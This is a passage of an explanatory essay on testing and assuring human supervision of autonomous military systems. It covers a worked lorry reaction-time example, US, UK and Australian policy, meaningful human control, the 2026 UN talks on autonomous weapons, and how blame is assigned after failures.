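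v(t + d) + v²/(2a) ≤ D.

A supervisor has six seconds to respond when a lorry is travelling at 8 metres a second, with a detection distance of 60 metres, a half-second delay and braking at 4 metres per second squared. Suppose trials show that 99% of responses take less than five seconds when a supervisor watches one lorry, and less than nine seconds with four identical lorries. The system passes with one lorry and fails with four, a difference that tests of the brakes and sensors alone would not reveal. To keep four lorries per supervisor, the army would have to reduce their speed to about 21 km/h.

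The results also apply only to people with similar training. If the army tests a system with instructors and then deploys it with recruits, it has no evidence for the combination of people and machine it will use. The claim should also state the length of the shift, because someone who responds in five seconds at nine in the morning may need eight by the evening.

Splitting the claim makes it testable. If a supervisor's miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, supervisors must catch 299 staged failures in a row. Testing the main claim directly would take about 30,000 encounters without a collision.

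The saving depends on staging the kinds of failure the lorry really has. If it tends to overlook people lying in shadow, testers have to show supervisors images of them, because images of people standing in sunlight would make the supervisors look much better than they are. The trials must also involve many supervisors, because one person catching 299 failures shows only what that person can do.

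Tate is optimistic that engineers can assure autonomous systems with existing methods, but he presents no figures showing that assurance cases reduce accidents. An assurance case is useful only if someone seriously tries to find out whether its claims are false. In the method's best-known British failure, a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 and killed all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case, which was meant to identify such dangers, was full of errors. The people responsible for it had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, and had treated the work as paperwork.

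### When the system changes after testing

Suppose a software update makes the lorry send fewer false alarms but detect objects at 45 metres instead of 60. Its accuracy score improves, but the supervisor now has about four seconds to respond, and even a supervisor watching a single lorry may need five. The earlier evidence about the supervisor is therefore no longer valid, even though the supervisor's behaviour has not changed.

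Engineers can run thousands of old recordings through new software overnight, but testing how well people supervise it requires new trials. If testers can stage 20 failures a day, repeating the 299 trials takes 15 working days. An army that updates its software every month would either spend most of each month testing supervisors or use each new version before knowing how well they could oversee it.

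A lorry that keeps learning in service is even harder to test, because after the first day it is no longer the same system that passed the tests. Ten lorries on different roads may also learn different things, so one supervisor would have to watch machines with different weaknesses. An army could let the lorries collect data but update their software only with tested versions. It could also add simple limits that learning cannot alter, such as a maximum speed. Both measures would make the lorries slower to adapt to the enemy.

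Tate cites work by Asaadi and colleagues on dynamic assurance cases, in which engineers update their confidence in a system while it operates. This method suits quantities that a computer can measure continuously, such as detection distance and link delay. It is less suited to the supervisor's understanding of the lorry, which may be out of date even when every instrument reads normally. Tate concludes that the traditional sequence of design, development tests and field tests can assure only the simplest combinations of people and AI.

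### What the United States requires

The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapons. Designers must make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The department also requires hardware and software verification, realistic testing, and training, doctrine and procedures for each system. After a change to a system, testers must check that its critical safety features still work.

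The directive does not require a person to approve every attack. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category roughly matches a human in the loop, and its operator-supervised category is closest to a human on the loop. A third category covers autonomous weapons. The Pentagon permits all three in principle, but senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

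The 2023 text replaced one from 2012. Breaking Defense reported that the new version is 24 pages long, up from 15, and adds a decision flowchart for officials and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for missing a chance to clear up ambiguities in the earlier version, and for allowing sales to other countries, which would end the United States' exclusive control of the weapons.

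Some flexibility in the word "appropriate" is reasonable. Defenders against a missile have seconds to act, while the crew of a surveillance drone may have hours, so one fixed rule would not suit both. But without a minimum for each case, a programme manager can decide what level of judgment is appropriate after finding out what the design allows.

The directive also leaves out much of the software that people worry about. The US Department of Defense excluded cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. Software that recommends targets to a human planner probably doesn't count as a weapon under the directive, even if it determines which buildings the planner looks at.

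Congress may give the requirement more force. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its draft defence bill for 2027. If the phrase becomes law, the requirement would be harder for a future defence secretary to abandon, but this would not help testers measure it. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) described pressure in the other direction, with an American push for fully autonomous weapons, but also reported a senior special operations officer's warning that troops must be careful that AI uses violence only where they intend.

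### The British debate

Britain's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Joint Service Publication 936, the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, turns such principles into duties within the ministry. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for the ethical use of AI.

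*UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* (Financial Times, May 2026) reported that ministers were reconsidering whether people should always choose the targets of lethal weapons. Some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the newspaper that there must always be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to remove the human "when required" because its adversaries would not care about having one.

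Carns insisted that his view was consistent with existing policy, and the wording allows that interpretation. The 2022 policy never stated that a person must choose each target, and Carns said that some British missiles already fly ahead, identify targets and strike them. The definition Britain gave the UN in 2024 is also a problem. Britain said it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, but it defined these as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. A government can therefore keep this promise even if it decides that very little involvement is appropriate in some context.

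Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that removing people from targeting decisions could put significant pressure on the legal rules about responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians. Experts consulted by the newspaper said no British commitment explicitly bans removing them. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, has complained that the official phrase is too vague to mean much.

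Britain's government began a review of the rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems in February 2026. In October, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the country's new government had strengthened its commitment to its AI ambitions. The reports show that officials were debating a change to the rules, but not that the government had adopted one.

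Meanwhile, Britain was buying software that could change the human role without changing the policy. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that in January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies to develop decision software for Asgard, a targeting programme with more than £1 billion in funding. Asgard contributes to a government plan to make the armed forces ten times as lethal within a decade. If proposed targets also increase tenfold and the number of reviewers stays the same, a human would still make every decision, but each reviewer would have a tenth of the time per target.

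Such networks also make testing harder. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* describes a system that must connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across land, air and sea, and argues that its success depends on organisations and trust as well as technology. An assurance case for one drone cannot cover an error that begins in another service's sensor and passes through three headquarters before reaching the drone's operator.

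### Australia's method

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a 2021 Australian report by Devitt, Scholz and others, organises the ethical issues around five questions: who is responsible for the AI, how people control it, how they can trust it, how they can use it lawfully, and how they can trace what it did. Developers work through a checklist, then list each risk in a table with the action they will take, a deadline and the name of whoever is responsible. For larger projects, the contractor also writes a plan for legal and ethical assurance.

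The table of risks resembles an assurance case because it links each concern to an action someone must take. But the research report that set out the method was not binding, and a developer can complete a checklist without showing that an operator will catch a mistake.

Later Australian policy has left gaps. Australia's 2024 government-wide policy on responsible use of AI exempted the defence portfolio. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, compares the standards of Australia's coalition partners and offers five draft procedures for units, because formal doctrine does not yet provide them. Allies are also learning to control each other's vehicles, so an Australian supervisor might one day command an American aircraft and a British boat that met differently worded standards for human involvement.

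### What a tester can check

In all three countries, the official requirements mix things that testers can measure with things that officials can only declare.

| Requirement | What someone can check | What remains a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable performance in realistic conditions | Failure rates in trials, including trials with jamming and deception | That the trials included what a real enemy will do |
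| Trained operators | How well they catch the machine's mistakes after training | That they will do as well in a long war |
| "Appropriate" human judgment or involvement | Whether operators have the information and time that a stated minimum requires | The choice of that minimum |
| Legal review of a new weapon | That lawyers reviewed it, and what evidence they had | That their judgement was right |
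| A named person responsible | That the person had the authority and knowledge to prevent the failure | That anyone will hold the person to account |

An armed force can make part of a declaration testable by setting a threshold. For the lorry, "appropriate human judgment" might mean that supervisors stop it in at least 99% of staged failures while overseeing four lorries at the end of a full shift. Critics and defenders could then debate the threshold and examine the results. Whether a person should make the decision at all is a moral and political choice for a government, which a trial cannot settle.

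### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and many governments prefer the term "meaningful human control", the requirement that people have enough understanding, time and power over a weapon to be responsible for its effects. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the term more precisely in 2018 by setting two conditions, which they called tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, a commander has a reason to spare fighters who surrender. If a weapon's software does not register surrender and the weapon keeps attacking a man after he has dropped his rifle and raised his hands, it fails to track that reason.

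Tracing requires that the system's actions lead back to at least one designer or user who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. An operator who approves targets in a few seconds without knowing how the software chose them may not meet this requirement. If the designers and commander do not understand the system either, no one meets it.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. The F-16's automatic recovery system probably meets both, because its actions match the pilot's wish not to hit the ground and the pilot knows roughly when it will intervene. A system can also fail both conditions even when a person approves every strike. The account is therefore stricter in some cases than a rule requiring a person in the loop, and more permissive in others.

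Testers could examine tracking by changing one morally relevant fact in a scene at a time, such as replacing an armed man with a surrendering one, and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes. They could examine tracing by asking supervisors and commanders to predict what a machine will do in unfamiliar scenes and comparing the predictions with what it does. A supervisor whose predictions are no better than chance does not understand the machine well enough to take responsibility for what it does.

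It is hard to decide whose reasons should count and how much. A commander may want to destroy a missile launcher quickly, while the law requires care for the family next door, and a system can respond to both reasons but weigh them badly. It is also unclear how well a person must understand the system. Few pilots could explain the code in their aircraft, so knowing a system's limits and likely failures seems a fairer standard than knowing its inner workings. But someone would still need to show that those limits are known.

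Autonomous weapons inherently make it harder to assign responsibility. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the person who activates one may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. Confining the weapon to a small area and a short time would reduce that uncertainty, because a commander can more easily predict what will be in a square kilometre of sea over the next ten minutes than in a city next week.

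### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but governments disagree about whether to add a protocol that would ban some of them and restrict others.

An expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be binding. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) set out three campaigning organisations' call for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol based on those elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama also proposed negotiations.

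The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. According to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relays a Swiss broadcaster's account, reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The conference's president, Julien Thoni, said the next two years of talks would clarify which weapons countries can ban and which they can regulate.

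CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. Most countries supported a binding agreement, but the convention works by consensus, so any single country can block one. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could view it optimistically or pessimistically.

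As of December 2026, no treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, and there is no agreed international standard of human control. Even with a binding protocol, governments would still have to work out how to test for compliance, because a drone that waits for approval may look identical to one that doesn't and differ only in its software.

### Who takes the blame?

A rule that puts a person in charge of a machine also provides someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest operator takes the moral and legal blame for a failure they had only limited control over, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

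In a civilian case in 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators criticised the driver's inattention, Uber's poor safety culture and its weak oversight of drivers. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was at fault, but Uber had given one person the kind of monitoring job that people do badly.

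Military supervisors are exposed to the same treatment, as the Army board's recommendation to reprimand the Patriot officer after the F/A-18 shootdown illustrates.

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, made a broader objection in a 2022 article on policies that require human oversight. He argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect. The policies may also do harm by making it seem acceptable to use faulty software and by letting agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the people operating it. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and then produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the decision.

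Green wrote about civilian government, but a military reviewer with enough time and independent information can catch errors that would otherwise kill people. His argument is a reason not to assume that a supervisor will be effective, but it doesn't rule out a supervisor whom testers have shown to be effective. His demand for evidence is close to Tate's third condition, although Green would also give the public a say in whether to use the system.

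Defenders of autonomous systems reply that the law does not place responsibility on the operator alone. In its 2024 submission to the UN, the UK government noted that Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful, and that Article 82 requires them to provide commanders with legal advisers. Commanders can be responsible for attacks they order, and a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, whoever made the mistake. The Australian method similarly calls for a responsible person at each stage of development and use.

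When responsibility is shared, each person may end up with too little of it to be held accountable. A programmer can say that the testers approved the software, the testers can say that the commander used it in the wrong place, and the commander can say that an expert had certified it. Criminal law makes this worse, because serious offences usually require intention or knowledge, and someone who wrote a faulty classifier two years before an attack is unlikely to have had either. People whom a criminal court would not convict may still face discipline, dismissal or claims for compensation.

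In May 2026, two Ukrainian drones heading for a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia instead. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military had discussed a theory that the drones had locked on to the Latvian facility by themselves, possibly because of jamming. If that theory is right, an operator who had chosen a lawful target in Russia could not have stopped the strike. The useful questions for assigning responsibility would be who approved software that could mistake one oil facility for another, whether anyone had tested it under jamming, and who planned a route from which a lost drone could reach a neutral target.

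Responsibility is easier to share fairly if an armed force assigns it for each decision before an accident happens. In the lorry example, the chief engineer would answer for the detection distance and the head of testing for the trials of supervisors. Whoever releases an update would be responsible for showing that the earlier evidence still applies. The commander would answer for using the lorries only in the conditions that the assurance case covers. Supervisors would answer for doing what trained people can do in the time available, so a supervisor would be to blame for being asleep but not for needing seven seconds when the design allowed six.

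Investigators can trace responsibility to senior people when records of their decisions exist. Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod disaster named individuals at the Ministry of Defence, BAE Systems and QinetiQ, most of whom were far from the aircraft when it caught fire. For the lorries, these records would include how many each supervisor was assigned on each shift. If a commander assigned six lorries to someone the army had tested with four, investigators would know to examine the commander's decision first.
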